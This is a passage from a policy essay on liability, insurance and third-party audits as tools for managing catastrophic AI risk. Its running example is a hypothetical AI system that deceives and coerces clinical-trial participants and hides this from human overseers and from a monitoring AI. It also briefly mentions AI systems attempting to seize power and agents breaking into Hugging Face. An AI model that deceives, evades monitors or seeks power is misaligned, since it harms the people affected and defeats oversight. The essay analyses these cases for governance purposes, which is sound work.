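Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after a near miss, while the developer can still pay. A near miss is an incident that did limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe. Courts would compensate the victims for their losses and also award them punitive damages to reflect the larger disaster that the developer had risked.

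In Weil's example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The people who deployed the system did not know that it would deceive anyone, so they could hardly have been confident that it would do so only in a drug trial.

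Suppose that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is 0.2% of $1 trillion, and punitive damages are therefore set at $2 billion. Each participant receives $20 million of this in addition to the $100,000 in compensation.

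A developer with $50 billion can pay this, and precautions against the catastrophe now save it money. If it had cut the risk to 0.1% before deployment, the punitive damages would have been $1 billion. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also considers diverting part of the award to an AI safety fund. This would reduce the participants' windfall, but the developer would pay the same amount and so have the same reason to take care.

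### Whether $2 billion is enough

The figure of $2 billion is right only if the developer is certain to face such a lawsuit. If it expects a 10% chance of a near miss that ends in an award, its expected punitive damages are $200 million, a tenth of the harm it expects to impose on others. For its expected damages to equal $2 billion, a court would have to award $20 billion. In general, if N is the expected uninsurable harm and m is the chance of a near miss that ends in an award, the award has to be N/m. The same reasoning applies to multiplying damages when only some victims can prove their case.

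Weil's general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that summarises the full paper. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1; if they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm. When all the injuries are alike, as in the drug trial, the last fraction is 1.

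Whether the formula scales up the award depends on CT, which Weil defines as the total compensable harm that one would have expected. With a 10% chance of $10 million in injuries, CT is $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives $200 million and the developer pays $20 billion. But when Weil explains how a jury would estimate CT, the explanation uses the harm the system actually did, because the company would presumably withdraw the system after it failed. CT is then $10 million, and the award falls to $2 billion. Weil's published example also uses the actual harm. The developer pays for the whole risk, on average, only if CT is the expected harm.

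Scaling up the award brings back the original problem, because the developer cannot pay more than it owns, even in punitive damages. If the chance of a near miss were 2% instead of 10%, the correct award would be $100 billion, twice the developer's assets. The remedy works in full only if N/m is no larger than W. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a near miss leading to an award must be at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe if the developer has $50 billion, and at least 100 times as likely if it has $10 billion.

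### When near misses are rare or suppressed

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the proposal would fail for catastrophes unlikely to come with a warning. Filan, in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, raises this problem for the most capable systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answers that some systems would fail visibly because they care only about a short-term goal. The system running the drug trial, for example, might not mind being caught once it had its results. Others might try to seize power and fail, harming some people in the process. Weil adds that a near miss does not have to occur, as long as developers believe that one probably would. Weil thinks other policies will have to deal with the risk if developers can be confident that there will be no warning.

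The requirement is strict because a near miss counts only if it injured someone who can sue. If a terrorist tries to make a pathogen with a model's help and fails, there may be no victim, even if the attempt nearly succeeded.

Incident data could help show whether near misses are common enough, but counting them is not enough. The question is how likely a given system is to cause a near miss compared with a catastrophe, so someone would have to record how many similar systems were in use and how many of them injured a person with a plausible claim. Neither samples of publicly reported failures nor a single striking case, such as the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, provides that rate. Even with it, the chance of a catastrophe would remain an estimate.

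Experiments could test whether near misses and catastrophes have common causes. Researchers could train a model to stop deceiving people in small tasks, such as recruiting patients, and then measure whether it also deceives less in much higher-stakes simulated tasks. That would give a rough value for EP. A good result might not carry over to more capable models, which may be better at telling simulated tasks from real ones.

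If near misses and the larger risk do not share a cause, developers could, as Weil concedes, remove the near misses and leave the larger risk in place. The company running the drug trial might have staff check every recruitment. That would prevent the lawsuit, but the system would still be disposed to deceive its overseers. The formula offers some protection against this if CT means expected harm. If a developer halves the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% without reducing the larger risk, the award doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, so the expected bill stays at $2 billion. If CT means actual harm, the award stays at $2 billion and the expected bill halves, so the developer saves money by suppressing near misses.

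Weil notes that the protection ends if a developer eliminates compensable harm altogether, but it starts to fail before then. In the drug trial, once the chance of a near miss falls below 4%, the correct award exceeds the developer's $50 billion, and the developer saves money with every further near miss it prevents. EP can't solve this, because dividing by the average only changes how the plaintiffs share the award. The total would be the same whether every injury had an EP of 0.2 or an EP of 1.

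Developers could also hide near misses. Ramakrishnan is concerned that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and this concern becomes more serious when one incident could cost $20 billion.

### What juries and courts would have to do

The award depends on the size of a risk that did not materialise, which a jury cannot observe directly. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would set the punitive damages in Weil's example at $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would set them at $20 billion. Weil responds that a regulator would have to judge the same risk before anyone has seen how the system fails. Juries already rely on competing experts to quantify harms such as pain and suffering.

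Weil also says the jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have judged it when the company decided to train or deploy the system, given the information the company had or should have had. Organisations that test AI models could examine the ways the system might have caused a catastrophe and estimate, for each, whether the system was capable of it and how likely it was to do it. Adding up the expected harm from each would give a minimum for N, since the testers may have missed some.

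Weil considers jury errors tolerable as long as they do not lean systematically in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This argument is weaker when awards approach the developer's assets, because an award that is too high may exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $200 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion in assets expects to lose only $5 billion if it is sued.

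The economist Robin Hanson has suggested setting punitive damages by a fixed formula, which would leave juries less discretion. Damages would rise with the number of items an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone. Weil finds the formula's weights arbitrary and doubts that such items have yes-or-no answers, but would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk well. A legislature could write such a formula into a statute.

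American law is a further obstacle because it normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that was merely careless, or that was careful but strictly liable, has shown neither. Courts also use the due process clause of the Constitution to limit the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1, and scaling up the award to account for a 10% chance of a near miss raises it to 2,000 to 1.

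Weil replies that, on the economic view, punitive damages are meant to add deterrence where compensation alone deters too little, whether or not the defendant acted with malice. Some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, and state courts could drop the malice requirement, but Weil does not expect them to. Decades ago, the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell made the related argument that punitive damages should make up for harm that escapes liability, and courts did not adopt it. Legislation is more promising. A state could remove the requirement by statute, and Weil suggests that this might also ease the constitutional objection by giving companies fair warning of what they could owe.

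### Sharing the bill across the industry

Shavell considered several ways besides compulsory insurance to deal with companies that cannot pay, and found a drawback in each. A minimum level of assets would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. For example, a developer with $50 billion could pay the $1 billion expected harm from a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, but not the full $1 trillion. Making a parent company liable helps if it has money of its own and can control what the developer does. The threat of prison might deter managers who would gamble with the company's assets, but criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

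*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the harm, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman bases the proposal on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed member.

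Suppose six developers with $50 billion each belonged to such a scheme. Together they could pay $300 billion of a $1 trillion harm. The $1 billion precaution would then cut their combined expected payments by $1.2 billion, so the industry as a whole would gain. But the developer that has to buy the precaution would save only $0.2 billion, while its five competitors would save the other $1 billion. The competitors would have to persuade, pay or pressure it to take the precaution.

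Friedman expects competitors to try to cooperate on safety. They might agree on practices and outside audits, or share tools for controlling AI systems, which are hard to profit from because others can easily copy them. They could also form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done, and offer better cover to members with stronger safeguards. The statute could exempt such agreements from competition law.

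If competitors share the cost of the harm a developer causes, the developer might be tempted to take more risk at their expense. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the developer exhaust its own assets before competitors contribute. Friedman would allow exceptions, because bankruptcy could disrupt important safety research or pass the developer's technology to a less scrupulous owner. In these exceptions, the competitors' contributions could be loans that the developer has to repay.

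The scheme depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and on how the law measures riskiness. Friedman suggests computing power, the number of a model's parameters and revenue from AI products, but these mostly reflect the size of a developer's business, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. A catastrophe could also destroy confidence in the whole industry, leaving the other five with much less than $50 billion each when they had to pay. The proposal's effect on precautions depends mainly on competitors supervising one another, but Friedman presents guaranty associations as a model for the payments, not as evidence that such supervision happens.

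### Victims in other countries

A court may also be unable to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer, which, Weil notes, may have no assets in the country where its system injures people. Strict liability in one country could also push AI development into others. As a solution, Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for alternatives in international arrangements for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. In Tran's example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can deal with the company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. A catastrophe would also have victims in many countries, whose compensation standards differ and whose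 courts vary widely in capacity.

Tran draws several principles from these other fields that might apply to AI: strict liability, compensation funds with many contributors, and channelling, which directs all claims to one party so that victims need not work out who was at fault. For nuclear accidents, private insurers cover losses up to a limit, and governments often cover losses above it. Tran questions whether governments should do the same for AI, since taxpayers would be taking on a private risk for a public benefit less clear than that of vaccination. Competition between states over AI makes a binding agreement unlikely for now. Tran does not propose a specific design.

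A fund could pay victims who could not recover damages in court, but its effect on precautions depends on who finances it. If governments pay, or every developer pays the same levy, a developer saves nothing by being careful. Weil makes a similar objection to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of American nuclear operators, required them to insure up to the limit and left the public to bear the rest. Weil argues that this arrangement makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A fund could charge each developer according to the risk it creates, but its managers would then have to estimate the same risk that Weil would have juries estimate after a near miss, and do so before any harm had occurred.

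## Insurers as private regulators

To charge developers for risk before any harm occurs, someone has to estimate that risk. Insurers already do this for ships, factories and nuclear plants. Several scholars therefore propose that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays victims when a court holds the developer liable.

An insurer sets a premium based on how likely it thinks a loss is. It can also refuse cover until the developer adopts safeguards, send inspectors, make the developer pay the first part of any loss, and reject a claim if the developer broke the terms. A manager who would ignore a 0.5% chance of disaster in some future year has to pay the premium this year. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes this as turning a very uncertain later cost into a very certain present one. The effect should be strongest for developers who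 are furthest ahead because they underestimate the danger, since insurers charge extra for risks that are hard to judge.

The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion in assets, and its model carries a 0.5% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the law requires it to have $20 billion of cover, roughly the most that commercial insurers could provide. An insurer that charged only for expected losses would set the premium at $100 million. The $1 billion precaution that cuts the risk to 0.1% would lower the premium to $20 million, saving the developer $80 million. It would also reduce the developer's own expected losses by $200 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $280 million for the precaution, instead of $200 million without the insurance requirement, but this is still far less than the $1 billion it costs.

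Insurance premiums also depend on the liability developers face rather than the harm they could cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that if gaps in the law or new legal protections spare developers from paying for the damage they do, premiums stop reflecting the risk, even where insurance is compulsory.

### When insurance reduces harm

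Insurance can also make a company less careful. The same developer could pay for a $10 billion harm itself, so without insurance it would save $40 million in expected losses by cutting the risk of such a harm from 0.5% to 0.1%. With full cover, it would save nothing unless the insurer noticed the precaution and lowered the premium.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents a general model in which insurance reduces harm, compared with liability alone, only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Those efforts include monitoring customers, safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they campaigned for compulsory airbags. The insurer can improve matters only if companies would be too careless without insurance. If they would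 already take the right amount of care, the insurer could at best undo the moral hazard.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that could gain from a law making such insurance compulsory. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout states that the research was complete before the job began and that AIUC did not fund it.

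Trout finds many reasons why frontier developers might invest too little in preventing disasters, a problem insurers could help correct. The companies are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. Start-ups that lose billions of dollars a year have more reason to fear falling behind than being sued. Safety research is expensive upfront, and competitors can copy the results. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so each company would like the others to pay to prevent one. Founders of young technology companies also tend to be overconfident, and some may count on a government rescue because politicians regard AI as vital to national security.

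Trout had expected developers' inability to pay to be the main problem, but concluded that other distortions mattered more. The largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion liability, and OpenAI or Anthropic might raise the money from investors. This conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. A $1 trillion harm would bankrupt most developers, but insurers could not cover it either.

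A single insurer that covered every leading developer would keep more of the benefit of safety research, because it would gain no matter which developer used the results. It would also have no stake in which of them won the race to develop AI. Most of this is theory. Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks consists largely of press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Neither is evidence about whether an insurer would do better.

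### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers, like insurers of AI, deal with fast-changing software, and they have had more than two decades to learn. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks, and they expect insurers to find it even harder to reduce the risks of AI.

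One reason was a lack of data. Most companies hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had no duty to report the attack and did not disclose it. Early policies mainly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies disclose those. Insurers then failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A victim of an AI-assisted attack may never learn that the attacker used a model.

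Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to look for weaknesses, which they could never do to a nuclear plant. Trout blames the cyber losses on the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden shift to remote work. Insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that they pay out in claims, later returned to its earlier level. It had been only 32.4% in 2017, despite two of the most damaging attacks on record. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain it. A low loss ratio also shows only that insurers charged enough and excluded enough losses from coverage, since their customers may have suffered just as many attacks.

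Cyber insurers have mostly assessed customers' security by questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has set the system up badly. Insurers that insist on closer checks risk losing the customer to a competitor. Trout responds that some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers. Such scans can find an unprotected server, but testing whether a frontier model could help design a pathogen takes expertise that Trout concedes is almost entirely within the AI industry.

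Because insurers could not measure precautions well, they set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid as much as before. Trout accepts that this wastes one of the insurer's best tools, but argues that even crude premiums discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity. A premium based on the number of users would give the developer of the worm-writing model a reason to release it to fewer people, but not to spend three months testing it first.

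Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Trout points out that insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual devices. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. But agreement among insurers is weak evidence that a safeguard works, and companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication. Experts have not yet agreed on many safeguards for AI beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits.

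The evidence is poor partly because of the lawyers whom insurers supply. After an attack, these lawyers may oversee the investigation and discourage people from recording which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. Trout concedes this and adds that lawyers sometimes keep the findings even from the company that was attacked. An insurer can reduce its losses by preventing harm or by making harm difficult to prove, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Trout proposes requiring more disclosure and making developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, which would leave lawyers less to argue about. Schwarcz and Wolff also want disclosure, but would put it ahead of liability.

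Neither side expects the market to insure AI catastrophes properly without government help. Schwarcz and Wolff do think insurers could manage frequent and visible harms, such as self-driving car crashes, and Schwarcz has accepted in earlier work that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. The two sides still disagree about whether an insurer of catastrophic AI risk would behave like a cyber insurer, with many small customers and many competitors, or like a nuclear insurer, with a few large customers and hardly any competitors.

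### Reactors, factories and terrorist attacks

Nuclear power provides Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. In 1975 a US government study, the Rasmussen Report, put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at about one in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. A 1981 study estimated that insurers' premiums implied a chance of about one in 400. A country with 100 reactors would have such an accident on average every 200 years on the government's figure and every four years on the insurers'. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' figure was closer.

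Some of this accuracy may have come from caution. A premium includes a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the probability it implies is too high unless the analyst removes that margin. The 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, and the premiums may already have reflected that accident, although Trout dates the insurers' good pricing to the 1970s. The insurers' own losses were also capped, and the most they will cover has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

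Pricing a risk correctly does not by itself reduce it. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool formed by insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for the worse ones. But it already insured the operators at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The operators then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and later a mutual insurer that accepts only members of the institute. After one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's two top executives. The regulator could revoke a licence, and everyone in the industry feared another accident. Trout acknowledges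 that it is difficult to judge what would have happened without the insurers.

Trout's second example of success is workers' compensation. In the 1910s American law made employers clearly liable for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. This comparison starts a decade or more after the law changed and spans the Depression and the Second World War, which altered who worked and in which jobs, and machinery improved during those years too. Even if the law caused the whole decline, liability and insurance arrived together, so the figure doesn't show how much of the decline was due to insurers and how much would have happened anyway as employers tried to avoid paying. Workplace injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn from each year's claims.

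Insurers failed to anticipate the risk of terrorism. Before September 2001, they usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stalled because lenders required insurance that nobody would sell at a reasonable price. Cover became widely available again after Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses. Insurers have since paid for detailed models of terrorist attacks, but the market recovered because the government intervened, and its recovery is not evidence that insurance prevented any attacks.

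Studies of pollution bear more directly on Trout's model. In the research Trout reviews, insurance sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution, but it appeared to reduce large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. One of these studies, by Judson Boomhower, found that requiring oil and gas drillers to carry insurance can improve outcomes. These findings support the idea that insurers try hardest to prevent losses when a single loss would hurt them. However, a leaking tank is a very small event compared with an AI catastrophe, and insurers could study thousands of similar tanks.

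### Price-Anderson as a model for AI

In the 1950s, utilities would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this. It directs claims to the plant's operator, whoever was at fault, and requires the operator to buy private insurance, which covers up to $500 million, according to TMIA's *Nuclear industry critics take aim at liability cap extension*. If an accident costs more, all the country's major plants must contribute. The Act caps the industry's liability beyond those contributions.

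Until 1975, the arrangement relied on a government guarantee. Congress then added the shared layer, which exposed each nuclear operator to the others' accidents. Friedman's similar proposal, that frontier developers cover one another's unpaid damages, assumes that they would then supervise one another. But Trout notes that the nuclear operators set up no effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island, when they had already shared this exposure for four years.

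*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends a law for AI similar to the Price-Anderson Act. It would apply to events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Trout doubts that a liability cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more cautious. Commercial insurers could cover only about a tenth of that amount. Trout would have the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer according to its risk. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the government charged nuclear operators an essentially flat fee for its guarantee, so making a plant safer did not lower the fee. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses the Act as its model, mainly to ensure that victims are compensated.

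Weil objects that Price-Anderson's liability cap suits compensation but not deterrence, and the same objection applies to Trout's plan. A developer whose liability is capped at $200 billion has no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits a company's losses anyway. That is true of a developer with $50 billion, which would go bankrupt before reaching the cap. The argument is weaker for the richest technology companies, which are worth trillions of dollars and could lose far more than $200 billion.

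In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, together with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Several of them work for a Japanese insurance group. They suggest insurers might also cover damages awarded after near misses. An insurer would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even though its policy could never pay for one.

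### What developers can buy in 2026

Businesses that use AI can buy insurance against some ordinary AI failures. The sellers include start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. Insurers are also removing AI from their general policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS regards this withdrawal as a form of regulation, because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure.

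Frontier developers have a harder time buying insurance. In January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the amount covered. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

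### Broad and narrow mandates, and who would supply the cover

A broad mandate would make many developers, and the businesses that deploy their models, carry perhaps $100 million of insurance against all kinds of harm. Trout expects insurers to compete for these customers by keeping premiums low and to learn about the risk only as claims come in, much as they did in cyber insurance. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Wide liability could also be an expensive way to compensate people. Mark Geistfeld, in a paper whose abstract Robinette posted, argues that many victims already have health or other insurance, so they would pay twice for the same protection through higher prices.

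Trout prefers a narrow mandate that would apply only to the few leading developers and to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, with no exclusions for infrastructure failures or for biological and other weapons. With that much at stake in a handful of policies, the insurer would have to work out how a disaster might happen and what would prevent it before any claims came in.

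The premium itself would do little to encourage safety. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year, but cutting the risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1% would lower the insurer's expected loss by only $8 million. The plan therefore depends on the insurer's power to set conditions and refuse cover, so the insurer would act as something like a licensing authority. The insurer would also have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $1 trillion. Trout argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the larger risks, as far as the two have common causes. Weil's proposal for near misses relies on the same assumption.

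Misuse is a further difficulty. Trout accepts that insurers find it harder to reduce losses caused by criminals, who can adapt to new defences. Insurance against kidnapping may even attract kidnappers, because they expect a larger ransom. Even under a narrow mandate, insurers would still have to deal with the risk that a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon.

No ordinary insurer would sell this much cover, so Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would receive any surplus, could lend the mutual their engineers, and would have a reason to object if another member was reckless. If developers refused to form one, the government could threaten to make insurance companies form a pool like the nuclear one, which would probably charge more. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising money from investors, who would buy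 bonds that pay interest in normal times and lose their value if a defined AI catastrophe occurs.

Members of a mutual would also share an interest in low standards. Courts judge negligence partly by industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its losses by keeping the industry's usual precautions modest. Trout recognises this problem and favours strict liability partly for that reason. The nuclear precedent may also make mutuals look more promising for AI than they are. Most of the utilities that policed one another after Three Mile Island served separate territories, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be revealing their most valuable secrets to a body their rivals help run.

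Large companies have a simpler option, a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have them. The premium stays within the company and no outsider examines the risk, so Trout would not let captives satisfy the mandate. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to safety auditors chosen by developers, because an insurer puts its own capital behind its assessment. A captive provides no such independent backing, because its capital belongs to the developer.

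## What a third-party audit can verify and whether audits change behaviour

Auditors, unlike insurers, do not pay out when a developer causes harm. Audits will make developers more careful only if auditors find the important problems and report them honestly, and someone acts on the report.

### An audit from start to finish

The developer in the earlier example, whose new model may be able to write computer worms, says that it has tested the model thoroughly and that its safeguards block dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers could choose whether to let anyone check such claims. Those that did granted access through private contracts and strongly influenced the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Some also paid the assessors.

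The auditor and the developer first have to agree on what to examine. Brundage and colleagues would include misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. For example, the public chatbot might refuse every request to write a computer worm while the company's engineers use a version with fewer restrictions. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the audit. A thief who copied the model's weights could run the model without any safeguards. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

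Auditors need to look at more than models. Records of how the company uses its computing hardware can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews and meeting notes can show who approved a release and whether anyone pressed the safety team to sign off early.

How much auditors can learn depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send it requests and read its answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internal workings, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the weights. They may also need a version without safeguards to learn how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed.

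The auditors then need a standard to judge the evidence against. They can use the law, industry practice and the developer's own safety policy, but no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI. For example, if the policy promises only to test for serious cyber risks, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran such tests and still learn little about the risk from computer worms.

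The company has a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor finishes the report. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would see a summary or an edited version. The report would list anything the auditor could not examine. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The findings would lapse when the company made a significant change to the system.

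### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit cannot support the same conclusions as a three-year one, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's findings. The levels do not measure safety, and an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

An AAL-1 audit takes between a few weeks and a few months and mainly covers one system. The auditors send requests to several versions of the model, switch some safeguards off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They might discover with standard tests that the model can write working attack code, or notice an obvious gap between the company's policies and its records. They would probably miss an ability that takes more skill to bring out, and they largely rely on the company's own account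 of what they cannot see. A very rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000. METR, an independent evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, carried out one of the first examples when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists and interview staff in several departments. They also confirm that they are examining the same model that customers use. In the worm example, they could establish that the company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure. They would catch sloppy work and selective reporting of good results. But they assume that the areas they did not sample resemble the ones they did, and that the company is not trying to deceive them.

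At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access and can examine any system or decision. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors. Continuous monitoring of the company's computing hardware would expose a large undisclosed training run, and the auditors would detect most attempts at concealment. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as the company tampering with the monitoring equipment.

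AAL-4 is for situations in which neither the company nor even its government can be trusted to be honest. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. An audit at either level could cost several million dollars a year, far less than the $200 million that a three-month delay would cost the developer in the worm example. The developer is therefore unlikely to object mainly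 to the fee, and has more to fear from a bad result or a leak.

### Internal auditors and the industry's own account

A developer's own staff know its systems better than any outside auditor and have far more access to them, but they work for a company that wants to release its model. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early, and to the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. Some companies have internal audit departments separate from their product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider these independent enough to reassure outsiders on their own.

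Some evidence suggests that outside testing changes products. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But these developers had volunteered for testing, and their own staff might have found the same problems later.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a narrower role for third parties, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI. In the Forum's view, third parties confirm that a developer's evaluations are sound, test its safety claims with independent methods, and supply skills or staff that it lacks. These tasks all concern the evaluation of models, so an assessor could do them well and still learn nothing about how easily a thief could steal the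 weights, or whether managers overruled the safety team.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. They usually assessed a model once and seldom looked at how the company made decisions. Companies often updated their systems afterwards without asking the evaluators to reassess them.

### True claims, proper procedures and safe systems

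A developer might claim that it ran 10,000 tests on its model and never obtained a working worm, that its safety committee approved the release, and that the model is safe. An auditor with enough access can check the first claim by reading the logs and repeating some of the tests, and the second by reading the committee's minutes and questioning its members. Confirming the approval establishes that the company followed its procedure, though the procedure may be poor.

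The statement that the model is safe is a prediction about every way in which people will use it. Suppose the 10,000 test requests were a random sample of what users ask. If the model gave a dangerous answer to a fraction p of all requests, the chance of seeing none in the tests would be

(1 − p)^10,000

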